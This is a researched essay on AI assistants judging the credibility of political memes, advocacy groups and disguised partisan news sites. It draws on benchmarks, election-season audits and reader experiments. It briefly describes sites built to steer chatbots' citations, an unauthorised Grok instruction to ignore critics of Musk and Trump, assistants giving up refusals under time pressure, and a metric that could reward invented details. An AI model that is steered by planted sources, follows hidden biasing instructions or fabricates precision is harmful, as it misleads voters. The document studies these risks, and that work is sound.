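The assistant then checks each claim separately. Council records confirm the 41 crashes. A reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, finds the photograph of the bus in a foreign news report. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* lists such mismatches between picture and text among the main forms of false claims in hateful memes. If the council records also show that none of the 41 crashes involved a bus and that 35 injured nobody, the photograph is misleading about how serious the crashes were as well as where they happened. The total of 41 is 18% below the figure before the bypass but well above the 30 of two years earlier, so whether it is a lot depends on the comparison. The meme contains no evidence that a second bypass would help.

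Next, the assistant can identify the persuasion techniques. The bus is an appeal to fear, and blaming 41 crashes on one missing road is causal oversimplification, or assuming a single cause where there are several. Naming the techniques may help the parent notice why the meme affected her, but it doesn't change the result of any check. A photograph of a real bus crash in the town would also be an appeal to fear.

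The assistant also looks for the meme's origin. The earliest copy it finds might be on the Parents for Safe Streets page or on an anonymous account with 12 followers, but an earlier one may have existed in a private chat or a deleted post. The person who forwarded the meme to the parent probably didn't make it.

Finally, if the meme's author is unknown, the assistant has no credibility judgement left to make. It can report that the number is right, the photograph is from elsewhere and the case for a second bypass is unsupported. Calling the whole meme "not credible" would add nothing and would cast doubt on a correct figure. If Parents for Safe Streets made the meme, the photograph is evidence about the group's credibility, and so is whether the group removed it after someone pointed out the problem. But a single meme shouldn't count for much, because one careless volunteer could have chosen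 the picture.

### Misleading, manipulative or secretly sponsored

People call a meme "propaganda" because it misleads, because it plays on emotions, or because it hides who paid for it. A meme can have any of these faults without the others:

| Version of the meme | Misleading content | Manipulative technique | Hidden sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign bus photograph, with the road-building firm named as funder | Yes | Yes | No |
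| Photograph of a real bus crash in the town, with the firm named | No | Arguably | No |
| "Crashes are up from 30 to 41", in plain type, with the firm named | Yes | No | No |
| All the yearly crash counts, posted by the firm under an invented resident's name | No | No | Yes |

An assistant can check a meme's content against records and look for techniques in the meme itself, but it usually has to look elsewhere for a hidden sponsor. Because each fault requires different evidence, the assistant should report them separately. The invented resident's crash counts, for example, are accurate, but the deception is a good reason to doubt anything else "he" reports about life near the bypass.

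### Persuasion techniques in honest campaigns

Much of the research on political memes is about persuasion techniques. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues, 2021) describes a shared task, a contest in which research teams test their systems on the same data. The organisers collected 950 English-language memes from 26 public Facebook groups, most of them political, and labelled each meme with any of 22 techniques it used, such as smears, slogans and flag-waving. They found loaded language, meaning words with strong emotional associations, in 492 of the memes, just over half.

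The Facebook groups included left-wing, right-wing and centrist ones, as well as supporters and opponents of vaccines. The labels don't record whether a meme is true. The organisers give "Vaccines. It isn't always about you" as an example of a slogan, and it makes a fair point, since vaccination can protect other people. The list of techniques also includes "doubt", defined as questioning the credibility of someone or something. An assistant that called Parents for Safe Streets unreliable would be using that technique.

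A charity appealing for famine relief will use emotional words because famine is terrible, so loaded language alone doesn't show that a message is misleading. If 30% of campaign memes were misleading, and loaded language appeared in 60% of those and 50% of the others, finding it in a meme should raise a reader's estimate that the meme is misleading from 30% to only 34%. At those rates, even a tool that detected loaded language perfectly would be poor at identifying misleading memes.

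In *UkrMeme*, Andrushko, Schmitt and Solopova (2026) applied the same labels to 200 Ukrainian wartime memes, which they regard as grassroots resilience rather than state propaganda. One has a museum-style caption describing a monument to Lenin founding Ukraine, made of "bronze, granite, Alzheimer's". It counts as both a smear and loaded language, but it is a joke, and nobody would take the list of materials literally.

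### What models can read in a meme

In the 2021 task, annotators found smears in 263 memes when they read only the text, and in 602 when they also saw the image. The best system scored 0.58 on F1, a measure that counts both missed techniques and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A program that always answered "smears" would have scored 0.35. The organisers had excluded memes with graphs or tables, so the results provide little evidence about memes that mislead with charts. A follow-up, SemEval-2024 Task 4, grouped the techniques into families and gave partial credit for choosing the wrong technique from the right family.

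Andrushko and colleagues used this part-mark scoring to test four small models. The best, GPT-4.1 mini, scored 0.61 on memes from the 2021 collection translated into Ukrainian and 0.38 on original Ukrainian memes. Random guesses based on how common each technique was scored 0.38 and 0.26 respectively. The models often found techniques in Ukrainian memes that had none, which the researchers think was partly because the models lacked cultural knowledge. Local jokes about a town's bypass might cause the same problem.

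Other tests also found many false alarms. *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* (Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models tended to see irony, metaphor and other figurative meanings in memes meant literally. Even when a model chose the right label, its explanation sometimes described things that weren't in the picture. In *ArPoMeme* (2026), a test on 549 Arabic political memes, Llama 3.2 labelled essentially all of them as both hostile and calls to action, although only 34% were hostile and 3% were calls to action. By contrast, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that models tend to overlook context and irony in hateful memes.

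Newer models are better at working out what a meme means. *IRON-Meme* (Bollici, de Giorgis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models could identify which social groups a political meme depicts, whether its maker sides with each group, and what role each group plays, such as villain, fool or victim. When given the correct answers to the earlier questions, Gemini 3.6 had an F1 score of 0.93 on the maker's stance and 0.64 on roles. Without those answers, it averaged 0.59 across the three tasks on a sample of 214 memes, while five untrained people averaged 0.49.

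An assistant may therefore interpret a political meme better than an ordinary reader does. However, Bollici and colleagues kept only memes on which at least two of their three annotators agreed, which removed about a fifth of the collection. The removed memes were probably the most ambiguous, the ones users would most want help with. Telling Gemini what a meme's format usually means slightly lowered its score for roles, from 0.65 to 0.62, perhaps because people often reuse familiar formats in new ways. The test didn't cover whether anything the memes implied was true.

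Low scores partly reflect disagreement among people. The two annotators of the Ukrainian memes had an agreement score of 0.78 on whether a meme used no technique, but averaged only 0.40 across the labels. On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on loaded language was 0.15, which Andrushko and colleagues attribute to how rarely it occurred. Some apparent false alarms may also be techniques that annotators missed, a possibility that *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) raises about news articles.

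*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) reports much higher agreement, 0.84, between a model's labels for tweets and those chosen by a majority of human annotators. But the annotators had already seen phrases that the model had picked out and labelled in the same tweets, so they weren't judging independently.

None of these tests shows whether models make more mistakes about one party's memes. The collection used by Bollici and colleagues leans conservative and includes many misogynistic memes, so it would be a poor basis for comparing the parties. The nearest evidence is *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), which had models adopt political personas and then judge whether posts and memes were harmful. The personas barely changed overall accuracy, but they changed how readily the models called something harmful, and on a political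 task the models tended to defend their persona's side. This shows that instructions can create a partisan difference, but it doesn't show that assistants have one by default.

A paired-prompt test would be more direct. Researchers could keep the bus and the number, change only which party runs the council, and compare the answers. They should leave out news outlets' logos, since an outlet's name can affect how image-reading models answer.

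### Highlighting rhetoric

An assistant could also point out questionable passages without judging whoever wrote them. Forethought calls this "rhetoric highlighting" and imagines software that works in five steps:

1. It splits a text into explicit and implied claims.
2. It retrieves the passages the text cites, along with other background.
3. Classifiers look for problems such as insinuation, selective quotation and misused statistics.
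4. It estimates how serious each problem is.
5. It chooses which problems to show, avoiding unclear or repetitive warnings.

Readers would see subtle underlining with one-line explanations and could hide any category. Writers could use the same tool before publishing. A volunteer at Parents for Safe Streets might learn in time to change the leaflet that "crashes fell 40%" will mislead people.

Forethought assumes that someone reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences a page, and that the software makes five 1,000-token model calls per sentence. That comes to 3 million tokens an hour, which would have cost at least $1 at December 2025 prices, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. This is too much for most people to spend on everything they read. But a 20-sentence leaflet would need only 100,000 tokens, costing between about three cents and several dollars, and a whole town could share the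 result.

Accuracy is probably a bigger obstacle. In the contest that Dimitrov and colleagues ran, systems had to mark the exact words in a meme's text that used each technique, and the best one had an F1 score of only 0.48. Newer models may well do better, but the answer keys for this task are also uncertain. *When Agents Persuade* (2026) notes that the annotators of a widely used set of news articles initially agreed little about which phrases used which techniques, although they agreed more after discussion. The same work found that people agreed much more often about whether a whole article was propaganda.

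A tool that underlined every emotional word would make an honest famine appeal look as suspect as a dishonest one. It would be better to flag misquoted sources and misleading statistics by default, because readers can check those, and make flagging loaded language optional.

### Organised support

If 40 neighbours post the bus meme, the parent may conclude that much of the town wants a second bypass. Astroturfing is hiding a campaign's sponsors so that it looks like spontaneous public support. In 2018 the New Orleans city council fined the power company Entergy $5 million over actors who had posed as supporters of its proposed power plant at public meetings.

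Identical wording is weak evidence of astroturfing, because real supporters copy posts from a group's website. Timing can be more informative. If 40 people each posted at a random minute of the same day, there would be a 58% chance that no two of them shared a minute. Ten posts in one minute would therefore almost certainly have a common cause, but that cause could be an email asking members to post at six o'clock, which is ordinary campaigning.

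To show deception, an investigator needs evidence that the supporters are fake or that someone has concealed a sponsor. Accounts that use stolen profile pictures and all promote the same series of unrelated causes are good evidence of fake supporters. Contracts, payment records and testimony from people who took the money can identify the sponsor. Social media companies can also compare login records, which an assistant normally can't see.

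An assistant can't tell from one copy of the bus meme how many accounts posted it, whether real people run those accounts or whether anyone paid. Searching can fill in some of the history. *MemeTrace* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a meme with a database of more than 21,000 others, then runs reverse image and web searches until it judges the evidence sufficient. On 100 memes, raters gave its reports an average of 4.84 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 4.21 for GPT-4o without search. The raters belonged to the research team, although two outsiders later repeated the exercise.

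One of the team's automatic measures treats hedges such as "likely" as a sign of low confidence, while others give higher scores for dates and names. A system trained to do well on these measures might learn to invent a precise origin for a picture. Search results can also include sites built to influence chatbots. Even a correct history of the picture wouldn't show who organised the 40 posts.

If the parent asks whether the posts are astroturfing, the assistant should say that it can't tell from the meme and describe what evidence would settle the question. She may be better placed to investigate than the assistant, because she can ask her neighbours where they got the meme.

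## Whether readers are better off with a verdict

During the 2026 US midterm campaign, several organisations checked which websites assistants used for political answers. The assistants often cited partisan sites and almost never mentioned who was behind them, so readers got neither a verdict on those sites nor the facts they needed to reach one. Experiments on readers give some idea of whether a verdict would have helped. Most of this evidence concerns news sites and single claims, and advocacy groups appear in it mainly as the owners of websites.

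### Partisan sites in election answers

In September 2026 NewsGuard, which scores news sites, published an audit of seven assistants. Its prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning disguised partisan sites. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), these sites appeared among the sources of 48.2% of the 168 answers (about 81), and only one of those answers warned the reader that a site was partisan. In 7.7% of all the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

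The rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Each assistant gave only 24 answers, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Ordinary election questions would probably produce fewer of these citations, because NewsGuard built its prompts around the sites. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but the left-leaning networks had published much more often.

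NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result. In May, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, would show its ratings next to the sources that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched its own chatbot, which answers only from publishers it has vetted. The audit may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for similar findings from a source that doesn't sell such products.

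In October, the broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, which looks like a local newspaper but had published only 16 stories, all about McCann. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes the full test. ChatGPT cited the Beacon or a related site in 19 of 37 answers. Gemini cited none of these sites, although it declined to answer seven of the questions. After OpenAI responded to NPR's findings, NPR ran one query five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time.

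Someone had built these sites with AI systems in mind. The sites explicitly allowed AI companies' crawlers, and each had a plain-text file listing its articles for language models. The security firm VisionHeight traced 37 related sites, and registration data showed that all of them were set up on 15 September, all but one within eight minutes. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites. One of the candidates they promoted told NPR that she didn't know either.

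An assistant could have told the user that the Beacon was about five weeks old and wrote about only one candidate, which would have been enough to make most readers wary. It couldn't have named the Beacon's owner, since NPR's reporters had failed to find out who it was.

The articles on such sites may be accurate, and NPR noted that most of the sites are openly partisan and link to sources such as congressional voting records. A site does harm when it looks independent. Suppose the road-building firm sets up a site called the Town Courier, which repeats the claim in the Parents for Safe Streets leaflet. A reader who thinks the Courier is independent will treat the repetition as confirmation and believe the claim more than she should.

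In Alaska, the Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, reported in August that One Nation, a Republican-aligned advocacy group, was behind The Alaska Navigator, and that American Independent Media was behind The Alaska Independent. A reader who learns that an advocacy group owns the Navigator can decide how far to discount its coverage of a Senate race without the assistant calling it unreliable. The audits show that assistants leave out important facts, which is at least as good a reason to report evidence as to give verdicts.

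A site can also become influential without posing as a newspaper. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former marketing chief at the right-leaning video service Rumble, used AI to build an election reference site called the Ballot Brief. In Washington Post tests quoted in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026), Copilot cited the site in 75% of its election answers and ChatGPT in 22%. Claude at first relied on nonprofit voter guides, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

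Werdmuller worries about the site's possible slant, but the mistakes he quotes from the Post's report are ordinary factual errors. The Ballot Brief credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the error. It also merged two candidates named Robert Garcia into one. Checking the claims would have helped a reader catch these mistakes, but a warning about Ezrick's former employer would not have helped with either.

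Assistants may use less trustworthy sources for the questions most likely to invite a verdict. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR investigation from November, which drew on a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. When researchers asked about opponents' criticisms of a candidate, assistants generally shifted to less trustworthy sources, including some flagged by Media Bias/Fact Check. Questions about whether to trust a campaign group often concern its opponents' criticisms too.

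A company also can't count on its assistant to withhold a verdict. NPR asked five assistants whom to vote for in New York, and all declined at first. When NPR said the user was in a hurry, four of the five soon produced lists of candidates for both a liberal and a conservative voter. Anthropic replied that Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts, and OpenAI said the experiment didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Both replies are reasonable, but a user who really was in a hurry would type much the same thing.

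### Errors in well-sourced answers

Better sources don't always make an assistant's answers more accurate. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 3,136 prompts about the news to four assistants. The company's *Introducing NewsBench*, published in May 2026, reports that about 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained an error, compared with 9% of ChatGPT's. In one example, Claude attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to a congressman who had died months earlier.

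Forum AI also announced that 90% of answers about the midterms were flawed. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. More than half of the answers must therefore have failed only for bias or for their choice of sources. AI judges graded the answers, after Forum AI had adjusted the judges until they agreed with its experts 86% of the time. The grading scheme counts any citation of a foreign state-controlled outlet as a flaw, although such an outlet can be the right source for what its government said.

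But some of the sourcing failures are hard to defend. When asked about liberals' views of gun regulations, Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online firearms retailer. As with the Alaska Navigator, a short description of the source's business would have given readers most of the information they needed.

### Why known falsehoods are easier to catch

Assistants did much better with foreign propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) tested six assistants on 15 false narratives, supplied by NewsGuard, that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. Researchers asked each assistant a neutral question and a leading one about each narrative. In one leading question, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six assistants rejected the premise.

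On average, the assistants debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. They left a falsehood unchallenged less often than search engines did. The comparison somewhat favored the search engines, because a results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so a page with one correction among nine false reports would have passed. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the assistants and the search engines, and Bing's failed to debunk the falsehood more than half the time.

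Some assistants gave the right information too late to be much use. When asked about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI did not say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and it repeated this at the end.

Assistants can spot a false Russian story about a monastery but not a fake newspaper in Kalamazoo. The propaganda questions were easier to check because each contained the false claim, so a search for its main words was likely to find reports about it. NewsGuard had also already checked all 15 narratives, and its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* notes that models begin to cite new debunks and reliable reporting as these appear. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools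 make more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

A disguised partisan site offers no such clue. A story about McCann's plan for lowering prices may contain nothing false, and the user asked about candidates, not about the Beacon. The assistant could discover the problem only by running another search about each site it planned to cite, and for a new site it might find nothing. The Alaska Independent's web address dates from 30 May, and the Juneau Independent's report came about ten weeks later.

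Sometimes the owner's name is public but hard to find. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) describes conservative "local" sites, such as The Angeleno and the Keystone Courier, that mentioned their connection to Lincoln Media only deep in their privacy policies. Few readers open a privacy policy, but an assistant could read one in seconds.

The same applies to organisations that resemble advocacy groups. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* examines the Hanover Institute, whose site includes a file that makes the site easier for language models to read. 404 Media tested three of its articles with an AI-detection tool, which classified everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. The institute doesn't name its researchers, but it says that whoever is responsible for distributing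 its work is named at the foot of every page and in a public register at the US Justice Department. An assistant would have to check a report's footer as well as its main text to find this information, which it could then pass on in a sentence.

Fake local papers were already misleading AI models in 2024. Lawfare cites a NewsGuard audit from that July in which ten leading models repeated one Russian influence operation's claims 31.75% of the time and failed to recognise sites such as the "Boston Times" as propaganda. The 2026 results suggest that models have become better at handling false claims, though the questions were different. They show much less sign of improvement in recognising who runs a website.

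Assistants sometimes assess a source without being asked. In the propaganda test, researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the Taiwanese president's resignation. ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited data. That gives readers a specific reason to doubt those numbers, and it would be just as useful to someone who had never heard a general verdict on Chinese media.

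### Whether beliefs become more accurate

A judgement by an assistant could give readers more accurate beliefs, make them rely more on the assistant, or change how much each party trusts it. One of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a reader who follows every verdict will rely on the assistant completely, but her beliefs will be only as accurate as the verdicts.

The best-known experiment on accuracy had discouraging results. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false, but only three of the 20 true headlines as true. It labeled four of the true headlines as false and gave an uncertain verdict on the other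 13.

On average, ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't make readers significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. Readers also became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false, and more likely to believe false headlines when its verdict was uncertain.

"Unsure" therefore isn't a neutral answer. In this test, ChatGPT was unsure about 13 true headlines and only two false ones, so anyone who knew this pattern should have taken "unsure" as a sign that a headline was probably true. The readers couldn't have known this, and the answer misled them about the two false ones. The parent could likewise misread an assistant's answer that it is unsure about Parents for Safe Streets. She would be less likely to do so if the assistant explained that it had found no checks of the group's earlier leaflets.

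Later work is more encouraging, probably in part because the models are better. Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied fact-checks that users of X requested from Grok and Perplexity in 2025. They also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But among posts that both assistants had checked, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false 13.6% of the time.

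Conversations with AI seem to inform people too. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for political information. In related experiments with 2,858 people, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that talking to an AI increased political knowledge about as much as searching the web. An assistant that draws on good documents may inform people better than the documents alone. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot built on the state's official voter guide and others a traditional digital guide. Those given the chatbot answered in-depth questions about the ballot measures better.

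These studies all tested information about claims, candidates or policies. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions* (2022) tested verdicts on sources. Aslett, Guess and colleagues encouraged a randomly chosen group within a sample of more than 3,000 Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts a rating next to links in search results and social media feeds. On average, the labels didn't measurably improve the news people read or reduce their false beliefs. The people who had been reading the most unreliable news showed signs of improvement.

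NewsGuard's ratings were careful and covered many outlets, so the small effect of its labels is a serious reason to doubt that verdicts do a lot of good. Most people may already have been reading reliable sites, which left the labels little to change. People can also ignore an icon beside a link more easily than a sentence in the answer they asked for. An assistant's verdict could therefore have a larger effect than the labels did, including when the verdict is wrong.

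### Reliance on the assistant

People follow AI judgements, sometimes more than they should. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception on Social Media*, Hoq and colleagues (2025) showed 1,000 people political news with credibility scores from an AI. The scores influenced how people saw the news more than likes and shares did, and they weakened the effects of partisanship and distrust of institutions.

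The experiment measured how people perceived the news, so it doesn't show that the scores left them better informed. A confident but wrong score might have changed their perceptions just as much. A score that moves a Republican and a Democrat towards the same opinion of a story is progress only if that opinion is right.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people checked claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanation of why each claim was true or false. People given explanations worked faster and were about as accurate overall, but they trusted wrong explanations too much. When people saw the model's arguments both for and against each claim, they relied less on its mistakes but still weren't significantly more accurate than people using search.

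This result fits none of the three positions well. A one-sided answer saves time but passes its mistakes on to readers. Showing both sides protects readers from some mistakes but doesn't make them better judges overall. The study was small, though, and it tested older models on claims that weren't about the credibility of groups.

Readers also have trouble telling when to be careful. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true and what isn't. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes Forum AI's finding that the answers that looked most professional, with the most impressive citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors. Readers who treat citations as a sign of accuracy will therefore sometimes trust answers they should have checked.

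Relying more on an assistant isn't always bad. Someone who stops checking one that is right 99% of the time loses little and saves many hours. But nobody yet knows how often assistants' verdicts on advocacy groups are right, so readers have no good way to decide how much to rely on them.

### Trust across parties

Partisans may accept an assistant's judgement only when they think the assistant is on their side. In the study of X, users who asked Grok for fact-checks were more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Both assistants rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats' posts. In the experiment by Renault and colleagues, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks when they were told that Grok had written them. Naming Perplexity had no such effect.

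Grok's association with Elon Musk probably explains part of this. If so, the two parties' supporters could differ in how much they trust an assistant's verdict on a campaign group, for reasons unrelated to the group. Readers who most need to hear that a group on their own side is careless may be the least inclined to believe it.

Even a brief accusation of bias can make an AI assistant less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message that the model was biased against their party. This warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, and in the transcripts, people who had read it argued back more.

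The warning can be read as a verdict on ChatGPT as a source. Whether or not ChatGPT is biased, it was correcting real misconceptions in these conversations, so people who discounted it kept more of their false beliefs. A verdict on an advocacy group carries the same risk. If an assistant tells the parent that Parents for Safe Streets is a biased source, she may discount the group's correct crash figures along with its exaggerations. Telling her which figure is misleading, and why, is less likely to have this effect. But 72% of the persuasive effect remained after the warning, so people still gave weight to a source they had been told was hostile.

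Assistants can win trust from both sides when they stick to material that both already accept. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Some of them used an AI voter guide based on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan reference site, and rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. They also reported less hostility towards the other party than voters who used their own preferred source of election information. The guide covered candidates and policies. Trust would have been harder to win if it had told half of its users that a group they supported was unreliable.

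### An experiment on advocacy groups

None of these experiments gave readers a verdict on an advocacy group. An older study of political advertising comes closest. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013), people saw an ad in which an unfamiliar group attacked a candidate. Those who also saw information about the group's donors supported the candidate more afterwards, which suggests that they discounted the attack. Disclosing facts about a group can therefore change how readers respond to its message, even if nobody calls the group untrustworthy. But the study didn't compare disclosure with a verdict, and it measured support for a candidate, not accuracy.

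A better experiment would randomly give readers one of three answers. The first would give a verdict on a group, with brief reasons. The second would give the group's funder, its record of corrections and any checks of its claims, but no verdict. The third would answer the reader's question about crashes or taxes without commenting on the group. Readers would then judge several new claims by the group, and researchers would have already checked those claims against primary records. The claims have to be new because a verdict is meant to help readers judge statements that nobody has checked for them.

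The researchers should also include some wrong verdicts and explain them to participants afterwards. If every verdict were correct, readers would do well just by obeying the assistant. Invented groups would be safest for this part, since no real charity would lose donors over a false accusation.

Suppose the readers judged this share of the new claims correctly:

| What the reader sees | Assistant is right about the group | Assistant is wrong about the group |
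|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 75% | 40% |
| Disclosed facts | 66% | 60% |
| Silence | 55% | 55% |

The facts do slightly worse when the assistant is wrong about a group, because it is then likely to pick unrepresentative ones. With these invented numbers, a verdict would beat silence if the assistant was right about more than 43% of groups, and would beat disclosed facts if the assistant was right about more than 69%. A company would need both the experiment and a separate measurement of its assistant's accuracy to know which answer to give. It might find that verdicts are best for large national organisations, which the assistant usually judges correctly, and that facts are best for little-known local ones.

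To measure reliance, the researchers could also put a link to the crash records beside each answer and count how many people opened it. If readers who saw a verdict rarely looked at the records, even when the verdict was wrong, the assistant would have replaced their checking instead of helping with it. A follow-up a month later could show whether they had become better or worse at judging a group without help.

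To measure trust, the researchers would need advocacy groups from both sides and readers from both parties. They would ask readers whether they still wanted to use the assistant after it criticised a group they supported. A verdict might make beliefs more accurate on average but drive away one party's supporters, who would get no benefit from later answers.

The experiment should also cover groups that the assistant doesn't mention. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe other headlines without a warning, since readers could take a missing warning as approval. An assistant that warned about a few notorious groups might likewise make the rest seem credible. Labelling some true headlines as verified removed the effect, which suggests that an assistant should say when it hasn't assessed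 a group.

Detecting a fairly small improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,570 readers for each answer, or roughly 4,700 in all. Detecting a difference of that size between the parties' improvements would take four times as many. The researchers would also need several dozen advocacy groups, because a result based on two or three could reflect something particular to those groups, such as a reassuring name like Parents for Safe Streets.

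## Who would control the verdicts

Even if experiments showed that verdicts help readers, somebody would have to decide the verdicts and could change them later. When an assistant calls Parents for Safe Streets unreliable, the cause might be its training text, an instruction from the company, an outside adviser, a licensed rating or pressure from a government. The parent would see the same sentence whatever the cause. The best-documented cases concern politicians, news outlets and a news rater, though advocacy groups appear in several as advisers, critics or targets.

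### Training text

A government can influence a foreign company's model by controlling what its own citizens publish, without contacting the company. In *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, Asmolov (2026) notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek often answers sensitive questions about Chinese politics with a message that they are beyond its scope. Its developers probably intended that. But he also cites a report that American companies' models gave distorted answers to politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Those companies had little reason to censor one language, so a more likely cause is that censors had already filtered much of the Chinese text the models were trained on.

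An assistant might describe an exiled human-rights group as a respected monitor in English and as a foreign-backed troublemaker in Chinese. Anyone could check this by asking about the same few dozen groups in both languages. The existing evidence, which Asmolov considers partial, covers political topics in general rather than verdicts on groups.

A company that wants to change one verdict will probably give the assistant a new instruction rather than retrain it. Adding an instruction takes minutes, while retraining takes longer and can change other answers unpredictably.

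### The Grok instruction

In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found a line telling it to ignore all sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk founded xAI, Grok's developer, and was working for Trump's administration at the time. Igor Babuschkin, another xAI founder, blamed an employee who he said had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He said the employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that Musk had not been involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

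The explanation may well be true, but it means that one employee could change what Grok told all its users about the company's founder without needing anyone's approval. Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had again changed the instructions without authorisation, this time by getting around its review process. It then began publishing Grok's instructions and promised stricter review.

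The February line told Grok to ignore sources that called Musk or Trump dishonest. It didn't tell Grok to call either man honest, so a rule against giving verdicts would not have prevented it. An employee could just as easily tell an assistant to ignore sources that say a road-building firm funds Parents for Safe Streets. The assistant would then report, in a sincere tone, that it had found no evidence of industry funding.

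### Anthropic's advisers

Companies also ask outsiders to help test how models handle sensitive subjects. In a May opinion piece, *Is the Left's Censorship Industrial Complex Pulling the Strings Behind AI?*, O'Neil (2026) attacks Anthropic's choice of advisers on extremism. He quotes a page on which Anthropic says it has worked with three organisations to "validate model performance on extremism": the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism, a research lab at American University and a centre at the Middlebury Institute. Anthropic has also joined an industry forum on terrorism.

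O'Neil objects that all four have cited the Southern Poverty Law Center, whose list of hate groups he has long criticised. Two former employees of the center founded the Global Project, and the director of the American University lab sits on one of the center's advisory committees. O'Neil acknowledges that the forum's connection is weaker. Anthropic replied that it works with "well-established and nonpartisan" organisations to help prevent people from using AI to incite violence and terrorism, and that it discloses these partnerships.

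Nothing in the article shows that the advisers affected what Claude says about any campaign group. Checking whether a model will write recruitment material for terrorists is very different from rating a parents' organisation, but the two tasks could overlap if an adviser defines extremism broadly. According to O'Neil, the Global Project treats opposition to mass immigration as rooted in hate. If its test cases reflected that view, training Claude to pass them could make it harsher towards groups that campaign for lower immigration.

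His better point is that the Global Project openly says it doesn't cover far-left extremism. A model could pass 200 tests about far-right violence without anyone learning how it handles far-left violence. Anthropic could fix this by adding a partner that studies the far left, which would be more useful than dropping the one that studies the far right. It could also publish some sample questions and the definitions behind the tests, so that critics could debate the definitions instead of people's past employers.

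### Licensed ratings

An AI company can also buy its judgements from a rater such as NewsGuard. Microsoft licensed NewsGuard's data for its search engine Bing, and in 2023 NewsGuard said that Bing's new chatbot was drawing on it. Under such a licence, the AI company decides how to use the scores. It might show them to users, rank low-scoring sites lower in a search, or drop those sites altogether.

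The NewsGuard ratings that appeared beside ChatGPT's and Gemini's sources in May 2026 come from NewsGuard's own paid browser extension, not from OpenAI or Google. The extension doesn't influence which sources the assistants choose. Its launch is therefore not evidence that either company relies on NewsGuard.

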